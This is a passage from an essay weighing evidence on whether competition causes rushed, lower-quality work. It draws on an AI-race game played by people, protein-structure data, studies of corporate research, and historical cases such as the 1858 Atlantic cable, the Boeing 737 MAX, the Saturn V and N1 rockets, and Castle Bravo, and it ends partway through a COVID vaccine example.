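In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied risk-taking instead of search. They analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and earned more money immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

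Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round onwards people in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

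The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the early results. People in this group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which suggests that a large enough difference in risk does affect choices. One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the averages and regressions both support this one. The evidence is weak because this group played later and had a different make-up. About 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

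The remaining findings are exploratory, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after the predictions had failed. The clearest is that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In one of their regressions, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. The rules of the game help explain this. The table shows the points a player could expect to earn by making the same choice in every round of a nine-round game, the average length.

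| Player's choice | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5 |
| Always Unsafe, 10% maximum risk | 109 | 61 |
| Always Unsafe, 60% maximum risk | 49 | 27 |
| Always Unsafe, 90% maximum risk | 12 | 7 |

At the two higher risk levels, always playing Safe does better than always playing Unsafe against a safe rival, but worse against an unsafe one. Copying the rival is therefore reasonable even for someone who dislikes risk.

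The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, has less support. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, being behind was associated with a lower estimated likelihood of choosing Unsafe again. In the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered, the effects of position and of the rival's last move were both close to significant but not significant. They caution that these are associations, because each choice depends on everything the pair has done so far.

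Every player in this experiment had a rival, so it cannot show whether competition makes people take more risks than they would alone. It gives some evidence about how risk-taking spreads once a race is under way.

### From gathering evidence to explaining a mechanism

The tile game and the sampling games are better evidence about competition itself, since they compare people with and without a rival. In all of these games, people gathered less evidence when they had a rival. The games are less informative about the size of the effect, because it varied widely between them and the players were students and online workers competing for a few dollars over a few minutes. They had no professional reputation to protect and no colleagues checking their work.

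Some features of real research would probably make people more careful than the players were. Tiokhin and Derex suspect that competitors would gather more evidence if each problem depended on solving earlier ones correctly. James Watson and Francis Crick, for example, could hardly have worked out the structure of DNA without Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images and Erwin Chargaff's measurements of its chemical components. Engineers who build each design on the last have a similar reason to get things right. Other features would make people less careful. Most scientists probably face a milder penalty for a false result than players did in the tile game, where a wrong guess lost players as much as a right one earned.

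These four studies measure how much evidence people gather or how much risk they take, not whether they can explain a mechanism. The tile game has no mechanism to explain, because the program reveals the colours in a fixed order whichever tile the student clicks. A student who turned over all 25 tiles would know for certain that the answer was yellow but would understand no more about why. To test understanding, an experimenter could give people a device with hidden rules, have some of them race to make it work, and then ask everyone to predict what it would do at settings they had never tried.

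## What data on real scientific races show

The players in those experiments lost at most a few dollars by coming second, but structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, can lose the credit for years of work. They also leave unusually detailed records, which Hill and Stein used to test their model's predictions.

### Why protein structures allow a test

A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a shape that helps explain what the protein does. Most structural biologists find this shape by X-ray crystallography. They grow a crystal of the protein, largely by trial and error, then fire X-rays at it and record the resulting pattern of spots. They then build a model of where the atoms are and adjust it until it fits the pattern. A patient team can get a better result by growing a better crystal or adjusting the model for longer.

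Since the late 1990s, most journals and funders have required scientists to upload each finished protein structure to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Its projects are comparable because every team is solving the same kind of problem. The archive groups near-identical proteins and dates the stages of the work, so Hill and Stein could see when two teams were working on the same structure at the same time. Software also scores every structure in the same way from the team's own data, so authors can't exaggerate its quality.

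Hill and Stein combined three of these scores into an index of quality:

- Resolution is the fineness of detail in the X-ray data, measured in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). Below 1.5 ångströms individual atoms are distinct, and above 4 their positions are meaningless.
- R-free shows how badly the model fits the tenth or so of the data that the team set aside while building it.
- The third score is the share of amino acids joined at implausible angles, which usually indicate mistakes.

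Hill and Stein also needed to know how important each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. They used facts available in advance, such as the protein's type, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how heavily other scientists would cite the structure. The predictions were rough, explaining about 18% of the variation in the papers' actual ranks. They call this predicted rank the structure's potential, and they compare structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

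They counted a race whenever two teams had both uploaded the same structure before either version was public. This leaves out any race in which the loser gave up before uploading.

### Important structures are rushed

The sample contains the first known structures of 20,434 proteins. About a fifth came from groups with little interest in being first, so the main comparison uses the other 16,215. In that group, high-potential structures were about 60% more likely than low-potential ones to be in a race (roughly 10% against 6%). Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner than low-potential structures, which typically took 1.8 years. Their quality was also about 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move a structure from the middle of the ranking to about the 24th percentile if the scores follow a bell curve.

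The figure for time is less reliable than the one for quality. It counts from when a team collects its X-ray data, so it leaves out the months spent growing crystals, and it includes the time spent writing the paper.

Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist to check whether the gap in quality arose because careless laboratories prefer famous proteins. The gap was still about 0.5 standard deviations, but the difference in time was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

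A gap of this size can affect how useful a structure is. A common rule of thumb is that designing a drug to fit a protein requires a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or better, and about 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories fall short of that. Drugs target sharper structures more often, but that may be partly because a promising drug target gives people a reason to produce a sharper structure.

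### Difficulty or haste?

Important proteins might also be harder to solve, which would lower quality even if nobody hurried. Larger proteins are generally harder, so Hill and Stein adjusted for each structure's weight and its numbers of atoms and amino acids. Adding these measures tripled the share of variation in quality that the analysis could explain, but shrank the gap between high- and low-potential structures by only about 10%. Size is therefore strongly related to quality but only weakly related to potential. These measures may miss other kinds of difficulty.

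A better check is to look at groups with little interest in being first. Structural genomics groups are publicly funded teams that have worked since the early 2000s to cover as many protein shapes as possible, partly to make later structures easier for other scientists to solve. They published papers on only 19% of their structures in the sample, compared with 83% for other laboratories. If difficulty alone explained the decline in quality as potential rises, quality should fall just as steeply in these groups' work. The table, calculated from Hill and Stein's estimates, shows how high-potential structures differed from low-potential ones in structural genomics groups and in other laboratories.

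| | Structural genomics groups | Other laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 1.8 months longer | 2.5 months shorter |
| Quality (standard deviations) | 0.26 lower | 0.65 lower |

The difference in quality between the two columns is about 0.4 standard deviations, or 60% of the drop in ordinary laboratories. Hill and Stein attribute this part to competition. The remaining 0.26 could reflect the greater difficulty of important proteins, which would explain why structural genomics groups spent longer on them. It could also reflect competition, since these groups publish some papers and may care a little about being first.

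Hill and Stein consider 0.4 a conservative lower bound for this reason. That is a bit too confident, because the subtraction works only if difficulty rises with importance at the same rate in both groups, and the structural genomics groups chose smaller and much less studied proteins. If the important proteins in ordinary laboratories were difficult in ways that size doesn't capture, difficulty explains some of the 0.4 too.

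The structural genomics groups were also much faster, taking about 0.6 years per structure compared with 1.7 for other groups, and their average quality was higher. They saved time by rarely writing papers, and their proteins were simpler, but their record still shows that a project can be fast without being careless.

Another check compares human proteins with those of other species. Human proteins have more medical uses, so they attract more competition and are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. They are slightly simpler than other proteins on average, yet their structures were about 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality. Teams also finished them about two months sooner. This is good evidence that racing lowers quality if competition is the only reason that structures of human proteins would be worse. But a team might publish a rough structure of a human protein and keep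 working on an equally rough structure of a bacterial protein, because the human one is useful even when rough.

In the simplest comparison, teams in observed races finished about five months sooner than other teams, but the quality of their structures was almost the same. The estimated difference in quality was 0.018 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Hill and Stein argue that observed races are a poor measure of the competition scientists feared when they decided how long to work. A scientist may worry about a rival who doesn't exist, or be unaware of one who does, and these mismatches make an effect look smaller than it is.

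That is probably part of the answer, but random error should shrink both estimates by about the same proportion. The time estimate is about 1/12 of the one from the human-protein test, while the quality estimate is less than 1/300 of its counterpart, so something else may also have hidden the difference in quality. For example, stronger teams might be more likely to end up in races, and their skill might make up for their haste.

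Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which difficulty could not differ systematically between groups. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine having early results for a project, and randomly told each one that a rival was either very likely or very unlikely. Those who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for the others. They also planned slightly fewer checks before submitting the paper, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of six precautions. The drop was 5% to 10% for the more substantial precautions, such as repeating the key experiments.

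In a larger version of the survey, with more than 8,000 researchers in ten fields, the effects mostly went in the same direction. The answers are about imaginary projects and come from the minority who replied, and people may not like to admit they would skip a check. If the answers are accurate, though, scientists believe they can save a third of their time at little risk to quality.

### What later teams repaired

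Rushed work does less damage if someone later improves it. Hill and Stein searched the archive for better versions of each structure and found that these eventually closed about three quarters of the gap they attribute to competition. An improved version took 3.1 years on average to appear, and the best version took 4.1 years.

Improving a structure usually means starting again with a new crystal. Suppose a team could reach a resolution of 2.5 ångströms in a year, but stops after six months at 3.0. A second team that wants 2.5 still needs about a year, so together they take about eighteen months to do a year's work. Some hurried research is easier to fix. Hill and Stein contrast structural work with the ornithologist Charles Sibley's 1960 survey of egg proteins from more than 700 bird species. If he had rushed and covered half as many species, someone else could have added the rest without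 repeating anything.

They estimate that re-solving a structure costs about $120,000. The archive contains between 19,000 and 55,000 repeats, depending on what counts as one, so the total cost of repeats since 1971 is between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion. Allowing for uncertainty about the cost of each structure widens the range to $1.5–8.8 billion. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

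Hill and Stein present these figures as order-of-magnitude estimates and consider them conservative because they leave out the cost of delays to drug development. However, they attribute every repeat they count to racing. Biologists would have re-solved some of these proteins anyway, for instance because their equipment had improved or they wanted to see a drug attached. The upper figures, which count every repeat whether or not it improved the structure, are therefore hard to accept as the cost of competition.

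### What losing a race costs

How much scientists should hurry depends on what they lose by coming second. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured this loss in 1,611 races from the same archive. In each race, both teams had already uploaded their structures, so the losers had done nearly all the work and would otherwise have published first. The teams' reputation and experience did little to predict who won, so it is fairly reasonable to treat the difference in their later outcomes as an effect of losing.

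The losing paper still received 44% of the two papers' combined citations, and losing made a project only 2.6% less likely to be published. Losing mainly affected which journal published the paper. Losing papers were nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals, and when Hill and Stein compared papers in the same journal, the difference in citations fell to 4%.

In *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists about a hypothetical race and compared their answers with archive data on real races. The biologists thought losing was much worse than the data showed.

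| | Scientists' estimate | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost by coming second | 59% | 21% |

These beliefs could explain why researchers rush even when the penalty for losing is mild. In the earlier illustration, a scientist who expects to keep only 41% of the reward after losing stops after about 1.28 years, at a quality of 0.72. If she expects to keep 80%, she stops after 2.18 years, at a quality of 0.89. Fear of losing may therefore do more harm than losing itself, and accurate information about the penalty might reduce haste without changing the rewards.

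Scientists' fear of losing a race is partly justified, because losing can also damage a career. Those who lost were about 6% less likely to be uploading structures five years later, and their later work received 20% fewer citations, or 34% fewer for newcomers. Newcomers therefore have more reason to hurry than the figures for a single paper suggest.

### Research that rivals can use

Although scientists gain credit when other people use their findings, a company may lose sales when its competitors use its research. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, asked whether this risk discourages firms from doing research. They studied 3,807 American manufacturing firms between 1980 and 2015, with scientific publications as the measure of research. To see who benefited, they checked whether a firm's own patents or its rivals' cited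 those publications.

Suppose a research programme costs a firm 10 and saves it 15 in developing new products. If nobody else can use the results, the firm should go ahead. But if rivals use them to improve their own products and take sales worth 8 from the firm, the programme is worth only 7 to the firm, less than it costs, and the firm should drop it. Society may still gain from the programme, since the rivals' customers get better products.

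The data fit this account. Firms published more when they were more likely to use the science in their own patents, and less when rivals were more likely to use it. A firm's research also added more to its stock-market value when the firm used it, and less when rivals did. These patterns held when Arora and colleagues compared each firm with itself over time. They also used changes in tax credits to try to isolate shifts in rivals' patenting that the firm had not caused, but they don't claim the relationships are causal.

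Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center was among the most inventive corporate laboratories of the 1970s, and many of its discoveries ended up benefiting Apple, Microsoft and 3Com. But Arora and colleagues note that inventions closer to Xerox's main business, such as the laser printer, earned back what the company had spent on the laboratory.

Companies have moved their spending from research to development in recent decades, and rivalry may be part of the reason. Patents increasingly cited company science between 1980 and 2015, but rivals' citations grew faster than those of the firms that had done the work. Other things changed too, including a large expansion of university research. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues found in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* that university science affects established firms' research and development only when it reaches them as inventions or as scientists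 with doctorates. A firm's decision to do its own research therefore depends on what it can get from universities as well as on its competitors.

Publication counts can't show whether a firm that worries about its rivals has stopped doing research or has continued it without publishing. Either would reduce the count, but only stopping the research would reduce what the firm understands.

The loss in this study comes from sharing knowledge, not from finishing late, so it is not strictly an effect of racing. When being first matters, competition can encourage research. Arora, Belenzon and Dionisi found that firms gain little on average from using public science, especially in crowded technical fields, but gain more when they are the first to use it, partly because they can obtain broader patents. Firms that take part in scientific research are more likely to be first. A company in a race may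 therefore keep scientists on staff to spot useful discoveries before its rivals do, even if it is reluctant to let them publish.

### When rivalry widens the search

A field can also learn too little because everybody studies the same thing. Economists call one version of this the streetlight effect, after the story of a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) describes how a moderately promising result draws everyone away from better possibilities, and how competition reduces the problem.

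An example using numbers from their paper shows how this happens. Five people each choose one of five projects in each of two rounds, and everyone sees the first round's results before the second. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth nothing, a 10% chance of being worth 6 points and a 20% chance of being worth 15. Any number of people can choose the same project and each receive its full value. With no information at the start, each person tries a different project. Each can expect 3.6 points in the first round and, once they know which project is best, about 11.0 in the second, for a total of 14.6.

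Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 6 points. Choosing it twice guarantees 12. A person who tries an unknown project while the others choose the known one can expect 3.6 points in the first round and 7.8 in the second, or 11.4 in total. So everyone chooses the known project, nobody finds the one worth 15, and each person gets 12 points instead of 14.6. An explorer's discovery would have helped all five people, but she has no reason to consider the benefit to the others.

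Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the idea with 180 people in an online game about searching mountains for gems. Revealing a medium-value gem at the start cut the share of unknown mountains that groups explored by 39 percentage points and made groups 56% less likely to find the most valuable gem. The researchers then limited how many players could profit from the same mountain. The medium-value gem reduced exploration by only about 20 percentage points when three players could profit, and had no significant effect when only one could, because the other players had to look elsewhere.

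Research on the genetic causes of disease shows a similar pattern. In 1982, scientists found a moderate link between Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder, and a gene called APOA1. Many then studied that gene, but scientists did not identify the real cause, a different gene, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, which affects the colon, turned up only weak leads. Scientists searched more widely and found the cause in 1991. Across 3,864 diseases, those with a moderately promising gene before 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough afterwards than those with only weak leads. The effect was smaller, but still present, where there was more competition.

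Competition also gives scientists a reason to leave crowded problems for neglected ones. Hill and Stein's data could not have shown this benefit, because each of their comparisons starts with a protein that somebody has already chosen. The benefit and the harm both come from the gap in reward between first and second place. When second place is worth nearly as much as first, scientists have less reason to rush, which could improve the quality of each project, but also less reason to switch problems, which could narrow the range of projects they attempt.

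How much rivalry widens the search probably depends on how long the alternatives take. Every choice in the gem game takes one turn, so no player can win by picking something quick. When projects differ in length, the preference for quick ones that Bryan and Lemus modelled could keep people away from slow attempts at explanation, even as rivalry spreads them across more of the quick projects.

### What carries over to engineering

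Hill and Stein expect races to lower quality in fields where people agree in advance which problems are important, where the runner-up loses something substantial, and where steady work reliably improves the result. Many engineering projects meet these conditions. An extra month of testing, for example, improves reliability by a fairly predictable amount. Explanation often doesn't meet the last condition, because a team may work out why a machine behaves as it does within a month, or study it for many months without success.

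Their quality index also measures precision, not depth of explanation. It records how closely a protein model matches the X-ray data, and a rough model may be good enough for a biologist who only wants to know what the protein does. Competition may therefore have reduced understanding in this field less than it reduced precision. The corporate studies don't measure depth of explanation either, since they count publications and patents.

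*Scooped!* reports that some teams had collected their X-ray data but not uploaded a structure when a rival published first. These teams took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams scooped after uploading, and their papers contained more analysis of what the protein does. They needed something else to contribute because the structure was no longer new. The priority rule may therefore delay some explanation until after the race, when the losing teams provide it.

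That is tolerable for proteins, which don't change during the four years a second team spends producing a better account of them. An engineered product may be out of use by then, and its makers will have moved on to the next version.

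## What historical engineering races show

Engineering has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank, so nobody can compare thousands of machines built in a hurry with ones that were not. The evidence comes instead from detailed accounts of individual projects by historians and official investigators. The useful questions about each project are what its makers did not understand, whether there is evidence that competition with a rival was the reason, and what it later took to find out.

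### The Atlantic cable of 1858

In 1856 the Atlantic Telegraph Company set out to lay a cable of nearly 2,000 miles between Ireland and Newfoundland, more than six times as long as any existing cable. A sharp electrical pulse sent into a long undersea cable arrives late and spread out, which limits how fast an operator can send words. Telegraph engineers called this effect retardation.

William Thomson, a Glasgow professor who later became Lord Kelvin, had worked out a theory of it. A cable stores electric charge, and the sender has to charge it up before the far end responds properly. A longer cable has more resistance and also stores more charge, and the delay depends on the product of the two. If *r* is the resistance per mile, *c* the capacity to store charge per mile and *L* the length, then

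delay ∝ (*rL*)(*cL*) = *rcL*²

so doubling the length should quadruple the delay.

Wildman Whitehouse, a surgeon turned electrical experimenter who became the company's electrician, called this "law of squares" a fiction. The historian Bruce Hunt (2020) gives the delays Whitehouse measured through various lengths of insulated wire in *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable*. The table's last two columns show the delays each rule would predict from his measurement on the shortest wire.

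| Length (miles) | Measured delay (seconds) | Delay proportional to length | Delay proportional to length squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 498 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 2.88 |
| 1,020 | 1.42 | 0.98 | 12.1 |

These results appear to count against Thomson. He replied that the simple law held only for certain ways of sending and detecting a signal, and that Whitehouse's batteries and instruments had affected the times. He also withdrew a pessimistic estimate because he had blamed retardation for the slowness of a 300-mile line under the Black Sea, when the main cause was badly chosen and adjusted instruments.

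Whitehouse and Thomson disagreed about how thick to make the copper conductor. Whitehouse had sent current through three separately insulated wires at once, found that the delay increased, and concluded that a thicker conductor would not help. Thomson objected that three wires are not equivalent to one thick one. Three wires together have a third of the resistance of one but store three times the charge, so *rc* stays the same. A single wire with as much copper as all three also has a third of the resistance, but it has less surface and stores much less charge, so the delay falls.

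Thomson was right, but the company could easily have found an expert who disagreed. In January 1857 Michael Faraday, the leading electrical authority of the day, publicly said that a larger wire would cause more retardation. So part of the failure came from ignorance that Whitehouse shared with better scientists.

The company also gave itself almost no time to learn. It registered on 20 October 1856, asked for tenders nine days later, and by 10 November had adopted a design recommended by three men who were not cable experts and who asked for no electrical tests. Whitehouse later said that he had requested three months to test sample cables, and that Cyrus Field, the project's American promoter, had answered "Pooh, nonsense". The delay would have made the company miss the summer laying season and wait another year.

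Field was in a hurry because he needed to raise money, not because he was trying to beat another company across the Atlantic. His New York firm held a fifty-year monopoly on landing telegraph cables in Newfoundland, so he had less reason than most promoters to worry about a competitor. The company's prospectus had promised a working telegraph by the next summer, and John Watkins Brett, another founder, told the later inquiry that they had needed this promise to attract investors. He admitted that the resulting rush had led to many of the project's problems.

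Rivalry between two manufacturers did some harm. Both wanted the contract to armour the cable, and the company split it between them to keep the peace. They wound the outer wires in opposite directions, which was embarrassing but easy to work around. Splitting the contract also meant that nobody could test the full length until both halves were aboard ship, which was a more serious problem.

The Atlantic cable snapped during the first attempt to lay it, in August 1857, and the company then had a year to study it. By the time it snapped, Thomson had found that supposedly pure copper from some suppliers conducted nearly twice as well as copper from others. He persuaded the directors to specify the conductivity of the 900 miles of new cable they ordered, and the supplier raised its price from £40 to £42 a mile. At that rate, testing the copper in the original 2,500 miles would have added about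 £5,000 to a project with a capital of £350,000.

But the original cable already existed, and the year's delay damaged it. The company kept it coiled in open sheds, where heat and air degraded the insulation, and Whitehouse's experiments required frequently cutting and splicing it. An extra three months before the company chose a design would probably have been more useful than the year afterwards.

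The ships finally completed the line on 5 August 1858. Whitehouse sent signals through it with large induction coils capable of thousands of volts. Hunt thinks these most likely worsened existing faults in the insulation. By early September the cable had effectively stopped working. It had cost £462,000 and carried 400 messages, according to a Victorian magazine article on Dickens Journals Online. Two of those messages cancelled orders for regiments to sail from Canada and saved the British government about £50,000, so people had good reason to try again.

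In 1859 the government and the company set up a joint inquiry, which reported in 1861. PBS's *The Committee of Inquiry* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that the causes of the failures "might have been guarded against had adequate preliminary investigation been made". The inquiry was not independent, since the company chose half the members, including its own secretary. But the conclusion reflected poorly on the company, which makes it easier to believe.

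The inquiry covered other cables too, and its figures suggest that Field's deadline was only part of the trouble. Hardly anyone yet knew how to make a deep-sea cable that lasted. By April 1861, companies had laid 11,364 miles of submarine cable, of which little more than 3,000 were working. The largest failure, a 3,499-mile line intended to connect Suez with Karachi, had no obvious rival and never carried one complete message between them. The British government had guaranteed it on condition that each section work for one month, and taxpayers ended up owing £36,000 a year for a useless cable.

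Learning how to lay a working Atlantic cable took eight years. Engineers needed precise measurements to check a cable during manufacture and to locate faults afterwards, and the failure of 1858 gave an important push to the development of standard electrical units, as Hunt describes in Not Even Past, a history magazine. Another attempt failed in 1865, and the company succeeded in 1866. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel had reportedly estimated at the outset that doing the job properly would cost about £2 million, nearly six times what Field and Brett thought they could raise. The final cost was very close to his estimate.

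### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing was trying to catch up with Airbus, which in December 2010 had announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular jet with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft but decided in 2011 to put larger engines on its existing 737, which it could deliver sooner. This decision resembles the pull towards quick projects in Bryan and Lemus's model.

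The new engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high, so Boeing added MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of the new aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both cases MCAS acted on faulty data from a single sensor and forced the aircraft into repeated dives, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

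The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the most detailed official account, explicitly states that competition contributed. The first of the five main factors it identifies is production pressure. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the report argues that the need to compete with the A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. The committee's majority staff wrote the report, so it reflects one party's view of a company and a regulator, but Field's case contains nothing this direct about a rival.

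It is less clear that a lack of understanding was the problem. Boeing's engineers knew how MCAS worked, since they had designed it. Their mistake was to assume that pilots who had never heard of the software would quickly recognise a false activation and correct it. Federal guidelines allowed them to assume a reaction within four seconds, but the House committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing therefore had evidence against its own assumption six years before the first crash, while the regulator and the airlines did not, which makes this a failure of disclosure at least as much as a failure of explanation.

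Boeing kept quiet about MCAS to avoid a requirement for simulator training. Airlines that already flew the 737 would save money if their pilots could move to the new model without such training, and Boeing used this as a selling point. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required the training. Emphasising that MCAS was new could have led regulators to require it. Boeing would have had the same incentive in a slow competition over price, so its silence also had little to do with finishing first.

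Weak regulation made this easier. Managers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Airbus was competing for the same customers and had no comparable disaster, but it was also ahead and had less need to hurry.

The eventual repair was fairly simple. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how often it could act, and regulators required simulator training. By then authorities had grounded the aircraft for about twenty months in the United States and Boeing had lost billions of dollars, as Levin (2020) notes in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*. Using a second sensor and reporting the simulator session honestly in 2012 would have cost very little.

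### Two rockets in one race

The race to the Moon allows a comparison between two competitors with the same goal at the same time. The American Saturn V rocket had five F-1 engines in its first stage, while the Soviet N1 had thirty smaller engines in its first stage.

The F-1 engine suffered from combustion instability, in which pressure waves build up inside the combustion chamber until they damage or destroy it. *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993) collects the surviving test records. In 44 early tests between January 1959 and May 1960, the waves started on their own 20 times. The engineers could not work out how to stop them from any theory of the time.

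In October 1962 the engineers began Project First, a programme that had to produce a stable engine on schedule and find out what makes rocket engines stable in general. Most of the work was large-scale parameter variation. The engineers tried fourteen patterns for the injector, the plate that sprays fuel and liquid oxygen into the chamber, and fifteen arrangements of baffles, which are metal dividers fixed to the injector's face. They also set off a small explosive charge inside the running engine to start pressure waves, then measured how long the waves took to die away. Without baffles, the waves never died away on their own, whatever the injector pattern.

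The F-1 needed about 3,200 full-scale tests, about 2,000 of them in Project First. The testing worked, and NASA reports no combustion instability in any of the 65 F-1 engines flown on 13 Saturn V flights.

The engineers also learned some of the causes. They built a chamber with transparent walls to watch the burning, and another that reproduced a slice of the F-1 at nearly full pressure. Larger fuel holes helped because they made bigger droplets, which burned farther from the injector, where the waves drew less energy from their combustion. The baffles were harder to explain. Most of the burning happened beyond their tips, and changing the number of compartments had no consistent effect on how fast the waves died out. The engineers suspected that baffles shielded small zones of slow-moving gas that kept the flame alight, but Oefelein and Yang describe this as conjecture.

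Two decades after the last Saturn V flight, they still considered the old test data the largest and most reliable source of information for designers. The explanation was still incomplete even though nobody had been racing to the Moon in the meantime, which suggests that the subject itself was difficult. This evidence isn't conclusive, because much of the money disappeared when the race ended. But that loss of funding suggests the race may have increased understanding, since the United States would probably not have paid for 2,000 tests and the accompanying research programme without a rival.

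By contrast, Soviet engineers never fired all thirty of the N1's first-stage engines together on the ground, though they did fire its upper stages. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, had decided against building a large enough test stand because he wanted to save time and money. Leonid Voskresensky, his deputy for testing, objected strongly. The engines also contained single-use valves, so engineers could not test an engine and then fly it. They fired a sample from each batch and flew the others.

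The N1 flew four times between 1969 and 1972, and each flight failed while the first stage was running. The second rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad. A ground firing might have revealed the vibration and the faults in engine control that ruined the first flight. It would have helped less with the third flight, when exhaust from the thirty engines interacted with the surrounding air and set the rocket spinning.

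The race can't explain this difference by itself, because both sides were in it. NASA fired complete Saturn V first stages on the ground before flying them. Soviet leaders approved a Moon landing only in August 1964, three years after the Americans, and provided much less money. Korolev had also quarrelled with Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of rocket engines, over which propellants to use, so the engine contract went to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau mainly built aircraft engines. Fernández Domingos and Han found only weak support in their game for the idea that falling behind makes people take risks, but the idea fits Korolev's decision quite well.

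Kuznetsov's bureau later developed improved engines that could be fired more than once. The Soviet government stopped the programme in 1974, before any of these engines had flown on an N1.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The designers expected an explosion equivalent to about 6 million tonnes of TNT and got 15 million.

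Their error concerned lithium. The bomb's fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Neutrons inside the bomb split the lithium to make tritium, a still heavier form, which then fuses with the deuterium and releases most of the fusion energy. Lithium comes in two natural varieties, which react with a neutron (*n*) as follows:

lithium-6 + *n* → helium + tritium

lithium-7 + *n* → helium + tritium + *n*

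The designers counted on the first reaction and treated lithium-7 as nearly inert, although it made up about 60% of the lithium in the device. Slow neutrons have little effect on lithium-7, but a neutron with more than about 2.5 million electronvolts of energy can split it. Fusion of deuterium with tritium produces neutrons with 14 million. The lithium-7 supplied tritium that the designers had not allowed for, and each split also released a neutron that could split uranium elsewhere in the bomb.

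In *Dark Sun* (1995), the historian Richard Rhodes traces the mistake to the Los Alamos laboratory's technique for measuring how lithium reacts, which could not detect the second reaction. Harold Agnew, who later directed the laboratory, told Rhodes that its scientists had missed the reaction entirely.

The United States was racing the Soviet Union. President Truman had pushed ahead with the hydrogen bomb in 1950, after the first Soviet atomic test, and in August 1953 the Soviet Union exploded a device that also used lithium and deuterium. However, this account includes nothing like Whitehouse's request for three more months. The scientists do not seem to have known that there was anything left to measure, so a later deadline probably would not have helped much.

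Racing may have contributed indirectly. Lithium-6 was scarce because the plant that separated it was new, so the designers used a mixture. If they had waited for nearly pure lithium-6, the same mistake would have made little difference. Secrecy also limited how many people could have noticed the error. The rivalry was the main reason for the secrecy, but governments would probably have kept the design of such a weapon secret anyway.

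The physicists learned about lithium-7 very quickly. Later the same month they tested a bomb made with natural lithium, which is more than 90% lithium-7, and it produced the equivalent of 11 million tonnes of TNT, well above the original prediction. They now had a cheaper fuel, but they still could not reliably predict how a new design would behave. Another bomb in the same series, tested in April, produced only about a tenth of the expected million tonnes.

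Fallout from the first test harmed people outside the project, reaching inhabited atolls and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, whose radio operator died that September.

### Vaccines against COVID-19

A race need not eliminate the slowest test. In 2020, dozens of companies and several governments competed to produce the first vaccine against COVID-19, and the leading Western developers still ran large randomised trials. Pfizer and BioNTech recruited about 43,000 people and gave half of them a placebo. Among those they followed for the main result, 8 vaccinated people and 162 in the placebo group fell ill. The groups were almost the same size, so the vaccine prevented about

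1 − 8/162 = 95%

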